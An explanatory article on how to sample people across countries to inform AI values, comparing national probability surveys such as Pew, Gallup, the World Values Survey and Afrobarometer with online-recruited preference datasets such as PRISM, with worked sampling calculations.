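# Sampling people across countries and languages to set the values of globally used AI

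## Sampling terms, and who is online and uses AI

A handful of companies run AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that people in most countries use to write, learn and ask for advice. Many of their questions involve values, such as how much a doctor should tell a dying patient or what a grown child owes a parent. Developers have to decide what a good answer to such questions looks like, but their own staff are few and, unlike the users, live mostly in a few rich cities. So developers, academic researchers and public bodies ask people in many countries for their opinions and preferences. Choosing whom to ask is called sampling. These groups use the results to train the systems, test them or write rules for them.

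### Two ways of asking

In a preference comparison, a person reads a request and several responses and picks the best one. Suppose the request comes from a woman whose father wants her to turn down a job abroad and stay to look after him. Response A encourages her to take the job and arrange care from a distance. Response B gives more weight to her duty to her father. Response C lists questions for her to think over and recommends nothing. If the person picks B, the developer stores two records, B over A and B over C. A large collection of such records is a preference dataset.

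Developers commonly use the dataset to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers B to A is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A)). The developer fits the scores so the formula matches the choices in the data, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. If 60 people in 100 prefer B, B's fitted score is higher than A's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and training pushes the model towards B for everybody, including the 40 who prefer A.

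The share of the sample drawn from each country can change which option the trained model favors, even if preferences within each country stay the same. Suppose people in one country prefer B 80% of the time and people in another prefer it 30% of the time. With 600 people from the first country and 400 from the second, B wins 60% of the comparisons. With 300 and 700, B wins 45%, so the gap between B and the alternative turns negative and the trained model leans toward the alternative.

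In an attitude question, people give an opinion without being shown an AI response. The polling company Gallup drafted one for its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. After an instruction to think about the future, the draft question read, "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?" Gallup tested it on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and many refused to choose, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on.

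Survey answers about feelings influence a model only loosely, by showing a developer where people are uneasy. A narrower question can lead directly to a rule. For example, a survey might ask whether a medical chatbot should tell the family about a grave diagnosis before it tells the patient. If most people object, the developer can add a rule against it to the document that governs the model's behaviour, then have human raters or another model grade responses by that rule during training. A researcher can also ask the finished model the same question many times and compare its answers with the public's. Developers don't have to follow the majority on everything, but they need to know what the majority thinks, and their estimate of that depends on the sample.

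### The vocabulary, in one invented country

In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 4 million use the internet. On the diagnosis question, 40% of online adults and 70% of offline adults want the family to hear first. The national figure is therefore 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 58%.

The developer's *target population*, the people the sample is meant to represent, is all 10 million adults. To draw a sample, it needs a *sampling frame*, a list or procedure from which it can select people. The cheap choice is an *opt-in online panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take paid surveys or tasks. Even if panel members answer exactly as other internet users do, the survey gives 40%, which is 18 points too low and makes a majority look like a minority. This is *coverage error*, which arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. Its size is the share of the population left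 out times the difference between the answers of people inside and outside the frame, here 0.6 × (40 − 70) = −18 points. Interviewing 50,000 panel members instead of 500 does not reduce it.

Sending out interviewers is the expensive option. A survey firm lists every district in the country and draws some at random, giving larger districts a higher chance. It then draws households within those districts and one adult from each household. Everyone in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which makes this a *probability sample*. The results can still be wrong if some people don't answer. Suppose the firm draws 2,000 adults and only 1,300 answer. The other 700 are the *non-response*. If they work long hours in town and only 45% of them would have said yes, compared with 65% of those who answered, the survey gives 65% when the true figure is 58%.

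In a *quota sample*, the firm sets targets, such as 500 women and 500 men with so many in each age band, and takes whoever comes until it has filled them, without selecting anyone at random. The sample then matches the country on those traits. But nobody can calculate a given adult's chance of being in it, so any margin of error depends on the assumption that the 30-year-old women who took part, for example, are much like those who did not.

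Survey organisations use different sampling frames even within one country. Ipsos (2025) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including India, for Google in autumn 2024. In 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and six other countries, and by phone in thirteen mostly richer ones. The Ipsos result for India can at best represent Indians who are online, while Pew's can represent Indian adults in general.

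*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. Let half of the invented country's adults live in the countryside, and let the online sample of 1,000 contain 800 townspeople and 200 rural people. Each townsperson gets a weight of 0.625 and each rural person a weight of 2.5, and both groups then count for half. The price is precision, because the result now leans heavily on 200 people. The *effective sample size* measures that price. It is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one, and the formula is (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights):

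Sum of weights: 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000

Sum of squared weights: 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5

Effective sample size: 1,000² ÷ 1,562.5 = 640

The developer paid for 1,000 interviews but gets only the precision of 640 interviews, so its margin of error on an evenly split question rises from about 3.1 percentage points to about 3.9.

The formula counts only the loss from unequal weights. Face-to-face surveys lose more because neighbours resemble each other, so that ten interviews in one village tell the firm less than ten interviews in ten villages. Gallup's September 2026 survey of AI use and attitudes gives a sense of the total. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 37 countries, and its margins of error ran from 2.2 to 4.9 points, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report. By the standard formula a margin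 of 4.9 points corresponds to a simple random sample of only about 400. (A margin of 2.2 corresponds to nearly 2,000, so Gallup probably interviewed more people in some countries.)

Weighting also corrects coverage error less than people tend to hope. The 200 rural respondents in the invented country all have an internet connection and a panel account. If they answer as other internet users do, 40% of them say yes, and the weighted result is still 40%.

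### Who is online

How much this matters depends on how many people are offline and where they live. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard estimates every year. In the latest, 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion are offline (ITU, 2026).

Those 2 billion are very unevenly spread. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers and 63% of rural people are online. Differences by sex and age are smaller, with 79% of men online against 74% of women, and 86% of people aged 15 to 24 against 74% of everyone else. In the previous year's edition, ITU estimated that 96% of offline people lived in low- and middle-income countries.

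An online survey leaves out a small minority of people in Ireland or Japan, but about two in three in a typical low-income country, even before anyone declines to take part. A phone survey reaches more people, but still too few. ITU finds that 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Lack of signal explains little of this gap, since 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Cost explains more. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income per head, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%.

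The 2025 edition gave 23% for low-income countries, but the change from 23% to 32% shouldn't be read as one year's growth, because ITU revises its past estimates as new data arrive. It has already raised its 2025 world total from 6.0 to 6.1 billion. The high-income figure fell from 94% to 93% between the same two editions, which looks more like a revision than a real drop in internet use. ITU also usually counts anyone who went online in the past three months, which includes people who occasionally borrow a phone and are unlikely to join a survey panel.

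### Who uses AI

Fewer people use AI than use the internet, and AI use varies more between countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents Gallup's results from 37 countries, published on 22 September 2026 ahead of a 140-country release due in early 2027. Cave reports in the New York Times article *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that 57% of adults in the median country had never tried AI. In the United States, 32% had never tried it. Crónica reports that use was highest in Singapore, where 79% of adults had used AI and 46% used it daily. In Malawi, 3% had ever used AI and only 12% had heard of it. In Brazil, 81% were aware of AI and 40% had used it.

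Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and, as Lau and Nugroho describe, skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who haven't. In Malawi, where 12% have heard of AI, roughly 120 of every 1,000 adults surveyed are asked what they think. A sample of 120 has a margin of error of about 9 points, even before any loss of precision from weighting. The survey's target population is all adults, but its attitude questions cover only adults who have heard of AI. Gallup's early interviews were encouraging on the separate question of whether non-users know enough to give meaningful answers.

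Surveys also need to define "using AI". Gallup found that an abstract definition confused people and that most participants took AI to mean chatbots, so its final wording lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. People whose phones sort photos by face, or whose banks score loans automatically, may well have answered that they don't use AI.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the AI user share, the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, by adjusting data that Microsoft's own products send back. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated share was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* gives the second-quarter estimates: 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 49.9% in Ireland.

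These numbers are well below Gallup's, probably mostly because the definitions differ. Gallup counts anyone who has ever tried AI, while Microsoft counts use within a single quarter. Gallup's median also gives Malta and China equal weight, so it is a poor guide to the share of the world's people who use AI. In the United States, a 2025 survey by Google and Ipsos found that 40% of the public used AI chatbots, up from 29% a year before, while Gallup found that 68% of Americans had ever tried AI. Some of that gap must come from growth and some from wording, but the published figures don't show how much comes from each, and all of them will be out of date within a year.

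### Whom a global sample could stand for

The target population was easy to name in the invented country, but a system sold nearly everywhere has at least three possible target populations. The largest is about eight times the size of the smallest.

The smallest group is the system's users. About two-thirds of the world's 8.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, and 18.8% of them, or roughly 1 billion people, used generative AI in one quarter. That fits reasonably well with the estimate in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* that more than 1.2 billion people have used AI tools at some time. Any single company has fewer users.

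The people an AI system affects are a larger group than its users, and nobody has a good count of them. They include job applicants whose CVs are ranked by an employer's chatbot and patients whose clinics use one to write up notes, even if they have never used a chatbot themselves. If reading an occasional AI-written web page counts as being affected, the group already includes most of the 6.3 billion people online. Under a stricter definition, it might be only a few times the number of users.

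All humanity is 8.3 billion people, or closer to 6 billion if the sample includes only adults, as most surveys do. This population includes people whether or not AI affects them, so it differs in principle from the population of everyone affected by AI, even where the two are similar in size.

The choice of whom to sample changes the answers. Cave reports that in Gallup's American sample, worry about AI was least common among people who use it every day, at 68%. The figure was 74% for those who had never tried it and 80% for those who use it less often. A developer that sampled only its daily users would underestimate how worried the public is.

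There are five competing views on how to sample people for a global AI system. Some researchers want national probability surveys, with respondents drawn at random in each country. Others would recruit people online and have them judge AI responses directly, as was done for the PRISM preference dataset. A third group starts from the target population, but disagrees over whether to draw one sample of humanity or a sample of the system's users. Advocates of community governance think communities should collect and control their own data, and doubt that outsiders should sample them at all. The most sceptical view is that no affordable sample will represent the world. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform: how much online panels in poorer countries differ from the general population, what it takes to reach people who are offline or have never used AI, whether a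 translated question still measures the same thing, how many respondents each country should get, whether to sample by country at all, and whether model-generated answers can substitute for those of people who weren't surveyed.

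## The case for national probability surveys

Supporters of national probability surveys think AI developers are struggling with a problem that social scientists have largely solved. The World Values Survey has asked people about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. In that time, its researchers and others have learned how to estimate what a whole country thinks, to within a few percentage points, by interviewing a thousand or so people. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that such surveys give a credible basis for matching AI to the world's values, "beyond what any feasible annotation effort could achieve". By annotation they mean paying people to rate AI responses.

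The argument for national probability surveys is based on how they select people. Guidance on consulting citizens from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) says that selection must be random and that every citizen must have an equal and known chance of selection. A sample of volunteers meets neither condition, however large it is.

Mattes (2008), a co-founder of Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion in African countries, adds that small random samples are accurate enough and that extra interviews soon stop being worth their cost. Afrobarometer gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for 1,200 interviews and 2 points for 2,400, so doubling the sample narrows the margin by 0.8 points. On this view, a developer with money to spare should spend it on reaching people already selected for the sample who are hard to interview, such as those who are rarely at home.

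Pew Research Center doesn't use opt-in online panels, a cheap alternative to probability surveys, to measure international opinion, because it doubts that they are representative and knows of no established way to check their accuracy across countries (*Survey Mode and Sample Design*).

### How a survey draws one respondent

The invented country of 10 million adults has 4 million households, half of them rural. A survey firm wants 1,200 interviews.

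It starts with areas. The Afrobarometer (2022) weighting protocol uses census enumeration areas, the smallest units with reliable population figures, and puts eight interviews in each, so 1,200 interviews need 150 areas. The firm first divides the country by region and into town and countryside, and gives each part its proper share. Here 75 of the 150 areas are rural. Within each part it draws areas at random, with a chance in proportion to their size. For simplicity, let size mean the number of households:

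Village with 200 households: 150 × 200 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.75% chance

City area with 800 households: 150 × 800 ÷ 4,000,000 = 3% chance

The firm then picks eight households in each chosen area, which gives a household a 4% chance in the village (8 ÷ 200) and a 1% chance in the city area (8 ÷ 800). Multiplying the chances from the two steps gives an overall chance of 0.03% in both places. The overall chances match because the city area is four times as likely to be chosen, but each household in it is then a quarter as likely to be picked.

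Few countries have a full list of addresses, so interviewers often find households by walking. Pew's interviewers, for example, visit every fifth home along a route. In the Gallup World Poll, a supervisor chooses the starting point beforehand and the interviewer then follows strict rules, according to Gallup. This is probably the weakest step, since an interviewer can skip a home that is hard to reach and may not be caught. Gallup has supervisors sit in on some interviews, contact some respondents again or listen to recordings.

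Gallup's interviewers list everyone in the household aged 15 or over, and the tablet picks one at random. Interviewing whoever opens the door would skew the sample towards people who are at home in the daytime, who are older and less likely to have a job. If the person picked is out, Pew's interviewers come back, usually making up to three attempts in all. Someone who lives alone has the household's full 0.03% chance of selection, while someone in a household of five adults has a fifth of that, 0.006%, so the firm counts the second person five times as heavily. It then weights the sample again to match census figures for sex, age and often education.

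The interview takes about an hour. Afrobarometer trains its interviewers for about five days and sends them out in teams of four with a supervisor. The interviewers read the questions aloud in the language the respondent chooses, so a person who has no phone and can't read can still take part.

Visiting eight homes in one village saves a lot of travel but makes the estimates somewhat less precise. When interviews are grouped like this, the effective sample size is n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of interviews, m is the number in each area and ρ measures how much neighbours resemble each other, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, 1,200 interviews have an effective sample size of about 890 in groups of eight and about 770 in groups of twelve.

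That matters for the World Values Survey, which sets its targets as effective sample sizes, with a minimum of 1,200 in countries with more than 2 million people. Its documented design for Myanmar had 12 interviews in each of 30 town wards and 70 villages, or 1,200 in total, so the effective sample must have been smaller unless neighbours there agree no more often than strangers do. Yet the organisers say only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than the minimum, so the rule seems to be applied less strictly than it is written.

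### Five surveys compared

Five programmes supply most of the material for this view. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study have a common origin, and in the 2017–2022 round they coordinated their fieldwork and shared a core of questions. Researchers combine the two as the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories but fewer questions than either survey alone. Gallup's World Poll reaches more countries and, by Gallup's count, uses more than 145 languages. Pew's spring survey covers fewer countries but has asked the most about AI, and Afrobarometer covers Africa in the most depth.

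| Survey | How it interviews | People per country | Languages | Time between rounds | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Mostly face to face; web, post or phone in some richer countries | Effective sample of 1,200; 1,000 in small countries, 1,500 or more in very large ones | Any that 15% or more of the population speak | About 5 years | Most of sub-Saharan Africa |
| EVS/WVS (European part) | Mostly face to face | Effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in small countries | Widely spoken ones | About 9 years | Everywhere outside Europe |
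| Gallup World Poll | Face to face; phone in North America, Western Europe, richer Asia and the Gulf | About 1,000; 2,000 or more at times in China and Russia | More than 145 in all | 1 year | Dangerous or very remote areas |
| Pew Research Center | Face to face or phone; mainly online in the US and Australia | At least 1,000 | Vary by country | 1 year | Low-income countries, China and Russia (in 2026) |
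| Afrobarometer | Face to face | 1,200 or 2,400 | The respondent's choice | 2 to 3 years | Everywhere outside Africa |

The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys recommend this mixture of methods and advise letting each country choose the design that suits it, provided that every stage of selection uses probability methods. A method causes problems, though, when it can't reach everyone. Gallup switched to phone interviews everywhere in 2020 because of the pandemic, which excluded people without access to a phone, including many in low-income countries. In 2022 it returned to face-to-face interviews in most of the places where it usually conducts them.

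The surveys also differ in whom they count as the public. The World Values Survey includes any adult who has lived in a private household in the country for six months, regardless of citizenship. Afrobarometer interviews only citizens and, according to its *Sampling principles and weighting*, excludes people in institutions, such as students in dormitories. Gallup's World Poll leaves out homeless people, nomads and places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. A developer who wanted the views of migrant workers without citizenship could get them from the World Values Survey but not from Afrobarometer.

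Survey coverage also has gaps in particular countries. For its 2018 round in Lebanon, the World Values Survey had a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing households were in the southern suburbs of Beirut and the former security belt in the south. Those places have distinctive politics, with strong support for Hezbollah in the suburbs. By the formula for coverage error, if people in the missing 7.6% of households differed from everyone else by 30 points on some question, the national result would be off by about 2.3 points. That error is tolerable in a national estimate, but the survey is useless to anyone who wants to know what people in southern Lebanon think.

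Missing countries are a bigger problem than missing districts. The World Values Survey's 2022 release covers four countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) and leaves out India, which is in the IVS data that Agarwal and colleagues used.

### What Pew found about AI in 2026

Pew's spring 2026 survey is the best recent example of the method applied to AI. Between 8 February and 13 May, its contractors interviewed 41,113 adults in 35 countries, plus about 1,000 in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Two more surveys covered 5,119 US adults in February and 3,488 in June. The interviews were by phone, face to face or online (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026).

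People in richer countries are gloomier about AI and work. Pew Research Center compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones and reported the median country in each group:

| Share of adults who say... | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in their country over 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| They aren't sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
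| They are more concerned than excited about AI | 40% | 31% |
| They are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| They have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| They have heard nothing at all about it | 9% | 28% |

The last row is the strongest argument for the method. More than a quarter of adults in the typical middle-income country have never heard of AI, and hardly any of them can be on an online panel rating chatbot responses. In Bangladesh, 4% of adults have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Singapore, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). In every country surveyed, better-educated people were more likely to have heard a lot.

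Because Pew repeats its questions, its surveys can also show changes in opinion. In Sweden, the share of adults under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% a year later, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). Among people aged 50 and over, it rose from 36% to 43%.

Random selection within countries does not address how the countries themselves are chosen. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of 12 places, a median of 43% of people trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. A year earlier, in a different set of 25 countries, the EU ranked first, followed by the United States and then China. The 2026 set was mostly middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more favourably. A developer who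 read only one of these surveys would get the wrong idea of what "the world" thinks, however well Pew drew each national sample.

Wording can matter as much as sampling. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Pew found more people mainly concerned than mainly excited in the median country of both income groups. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. Pew asks people which feeling is stronger or whether they feel both equally, while Gallup asks about each feeling separately, so somebody can report being happy about AI without weighing that against any worries. The two organisations also surveyed different sets of countries, and Gallup skips these questions for people who haven't heard of AI.

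### How survey answers reached AI research

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, turned this kind of survey into a test for language models. Their paper, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers people gave in each country. Of these questions, 2,203 came from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

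They put the questions to a model and recorded the probability it gave each answer. For each question they then compared the model's probabilities, P, with the shares of a country's respondents who chose each answer, Q. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

M is the average of P and Q. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) over all the answers, and it grows as P moves away from M. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 1 if the model and the country match exactly and 0 if they have no answer in common. Averaging the scores over all questions gives one score per country.

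One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among those surveyed, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If these are treated as the only two answers, the formula gives the model a similarity of about 0.55 with the United States, 0.49 with Turkey and 0.22 with Russia.

The model chose the same answer as most Americans, but its American score was only 0.55 because it was almost certain of that answer and they were split. A model scores highest when its answers are split the same way as the public's. That makes sense if the aim is to reflect the range of opinion, but a developer who must choose one behaviour for a medical chatbot may care more about which answer is most common.

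Durmus and colleagues ran three experiments:

- With the questions as written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- When they asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers moved towards that country, sometimes as caricature. Asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave a 73.9% probability to calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. About 31% of Russians say so, roughly the same as Americans.
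- When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the answers did not become closest to those of people who speak these languages.

Durmus and colleagues' results give some support to the case for national surveys. The people whose feedback trained the model they tested were mostly North Americans, and the model's answers were closest to those of North Americans and people in broadly similar countries. They think the English training text and feedback are the likely cause. But they tested only one model, now several generations old, and never varied who gave the feedback, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the feedback sample from the effect of the training text.

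Developers can use GlobalOpinionQA to measure how far a finished model is from public opinion, but it contains no training data. Agarwal and colleagues have since tried to create some by having language models write preference comparisons from people's IVS answers.

### The main objections

The most serious objection is that nobody wrote these questions with AI in mind. One item in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether employers should give priority to people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce. If 70% of a country agrees, an assistant asked by an employer there to shortlist applicants might follow the majority, follow the law or ask the employer, and the survey doesn't help to choose between them. Durmus and colleagues warn that the surveys' validity as a measure of language models is limited. Researchers also dispute whether the answers are comparable across languages. Some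 questions are more relevant than others, and Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 41 of 59 groups of IVS questions that deal with what people ought to do.

Better questions could go into the same surveys. Pew and Gallup have shown that adding AI questions to an existing survey works, though their questions are about jobs, feelings and regulators, not how an assistant should respond. Preference comparisons would be harder to fit in, because reading two 150-word responses aloud takes about two minutes, so ten comparisons would fill perhaps 25 minutes of an hour-long interview. But a developer would get 12,000 comparisons from 1,200 randomly chosen people, which seems worth the time.

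New national probability surveys would need funding. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, announces a £1 million research grant for the next British round of the World Values Survey, and that covers only one country, though an expensive one. Reusing existing answers is much cheaper, but the World Values Survey's licence for its 2017–2022 data rules out commercial use, so a company would presumably need permission before training a product on it.

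The long wait between rounds is a bigger weakness for some questions than for others. The latest IVS round began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The World Values Survey started its next wave in January 2024, and the first country in the European Values Study's new round began interviews in December 2025, according to the study's *Survey 2026*. A 2023 agreement between the two scheduled their joint European survey for 2026 and 2027 (European Values Study, 2023), so a complete new IVS is very unlikely to appear before 2027.

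Ideas about what children owe their parents probably don't change much in that time, but opinions about AI do, as the young Swedes show. Yearly surveys track such changes better. Pew also tries to interview in all its countries at about the same time, so that a big event doesn't fall between one country's interviews and another's. The last World Values Survey wave ran from before the pandemic until after its worst years, which makes some comparisons between countries doubtful.

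Random selection also guarantees less when most people refuse to take part. Pew invited 5,854 members of a standing panel to its February 2026 survey in the United States, and 5,119 (87%) responded. But Pew Research Center (2026) puts the response rate at 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. At that rate, respondents have largely selected themselves. Unlike the owner of an opt-in panel, Pew knows how many people it lost. It can correct for traits like age and education, but not for whatever makes 3 people in 100 willing to answer surveys. Afrobarometer reports that face-to-face surveys usually have high response rates, so probability surveys may work best in the poorer countries where online panels leave out the most people.

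Authoritarian governments can refuse permission for a survey or strike out questions, and people living under them may not tell a stranger what they think. Pew surveyed neither China nor Russia in 2026. The World Values Survey's last wave included both, along with Iran, Egypt and Vietnam, but even a well-drawn sample gives poor data if people are afraid to answer honestly. The sampling procedure may add to their fear, because the interviewer comes to the respondent's home, lists the household and returns if the chosen person is out, so nobody can feel anonymous. An online panel has the advantage here, at least if its members trust it.

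Survey researchers have a partial remedy, the list experiment. To estimate how many people think the government should not monitor what citizens ask an AI, they read three harmless statements to half the sample, and the same three plus the sensitive one to the other half. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. With 1,200 respondents the margin of error is around 10 points, compared with about 3 for a direct question, so the technique suits a few sensitive questions rather than a whole questionnaire.

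## The case for recruiting people online to judge AI responses

A developer who knows that most people in a country call religion very important still doesn't know what a chatbot should write to somebody there whose mother has just died. A religious person might want the assistant to speak of God, or might find that presumptuous from a machine. Many AI researchers therefore think the only way to learn which response people want is to show them several and let them choose. Since the answer may differ between countries, the people choosing have to come from many countries. Recruiting them online makes that affordable, and supporters of this view accept a less representative sample in exchange.

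There is some evidence that abstract answers are a poor guide to how people judge actual responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to show on a slider how far they agreed that an AI should be factual, creative, safe and so on. The same people then talked to AI models and, after each conversation, rated how much those qualities had mattered in their choice of the best response. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though the researchers acknowledge that the models, the topics or the design of the task may explain part of that.

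The abstract answers were also little help on the contested questions. Nearly everyone wanted an AI to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. People's answers on whether it should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

### How PRISM worked

Each participant held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with a hidden score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two versions of each reply for the participant to rate. Unlike a simple choice, a slider captures how strongly someone prefers a response, although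 one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

Kirk and colleagues collected 68,371 ratings this way between late November and late December 2023. They paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, which came to about £15,750, or 23p per rating, before any fees to the recruitment site. The next British round of the World Values Survey has a £1 million grant, which presumably pays for much more than interviews, but the difference in cost helps explain why AI researchers recruit online.

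Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an opt-in online panel that many academics use. All the participants spoke English, and they were born in 75 countries. Prolific could match a sample of 300 to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only in the UK and the US, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, wherever Prolific had more than one eligible worker. They set quotas to give each world region a similar number of people, because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have greatly outnumbered everyone else. They also balanced each national sample by gender where they could.

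If the UK and the US account for 600 of PRISM's 1,500 participants, the other 33 countries average about 27 each. A simple random sample of 27 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so PRISM can support some conclusions about regions but very few about a single country such as Kenya. Its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and 84% had already used a language model, directly or inside another product, when ChatGPT was a year old. Agarwal and colleagues object that PRISM lacks diversity of values and leans heavily towards Western countries. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, concede much of this.

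### Who chooses the model

PRISM's most useful experiment on sampling tested what happens when a few people pick a model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues drew small groups from the US and UK samples and treated the model each group rated highest on average as its choice. They then measured how well that model suited the whole national sample, and separately how well it suited people who were not male, not white or under 45. Their two measures were the model's average rating and how often people who saw it rated it top.

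Four of the sampling schemes drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole national sample. Three others drew 100 people from only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model because chance has a larger effect on their average ratings. In a hypothetical case, model X is better than model Y by 4 points on average, and the difference between a person's ratings of the two models has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 10 people, the measured lead has a standard error of 30 ÷ √10, or about 9.5 points, and Y comes out ahead by chance about 34% of the time. With 100 people, the standard error is 3 points and Y comes out ahead about 9% of the time.

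Leaving people out generally hurt the people left out. In the US, 100 people from the full sample chose better for the whole sample than 100 men did, in that the mixed group was at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction. A hundred white Americans seem to have chosen better for the sample as a whole than a hundred Americans of all races, but worse for those who weren't white. This is probably because the white majority's favourite counts for most in the overall average, and an all-white group finds that favourite more reliably. A developer who checked only the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white group.

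The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the time when it appeared. It usually had three rivals, so a model of average appeal would have won about 25% of the time. Still, people preferred another model more than half the time, and the winner's share could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. A better sample can't remove that disagreement, but it can keep a developer from misjudging how large it is.

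The experiment covers only two rich English-speaking countries, so it doesn't show what happens when a whole country has no say. To compare regions, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by imagining someone who keeps switching from one model to another, with a probability that depends on how often the second beats the first. The models this person spends the most time on rank highest. One small model from the French company Mistral gained seven places among participants in Africa, and one of Meta's Llama models lost seven in Asia. I wouldn't make much of these changes, because random groups of 100 people also disagreed considerably about the top ten, and the regional groups were probably not much larger.

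### When the responses are all alike

PRISM tried to widen the pool of people who judge AI responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a wider pool teaches a model little if the responses people choose between are nearly the same. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, tested this idea on a much larger scale.

Zhang and colleagues began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them and matched each national sample by age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race. These are closer to quota samples than to probability samples, because YouGov recruits from panels that people choose to join, though Zhang and colleagues call the samples nationally representative.

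Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, in a main language of their country. Each request came with four responses, and participants picked the one they liked best. The researchers had prepared three of the responses, two at opposite ends of some value and one balanced between them. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

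For 70% of the requests, the responses differed along one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal freedom. A secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and the person's score was the average. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models, 20 times each. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as more secular or more traditional than the balanced response, and did the same for the other scale. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80 to 91% of the time.

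In all five countries, people clustered around the balanced middle, with sizeable minorities far from it in every direction. Nearly all the models' English answers were secular and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score any model got on each scale and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred responses that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models gave.

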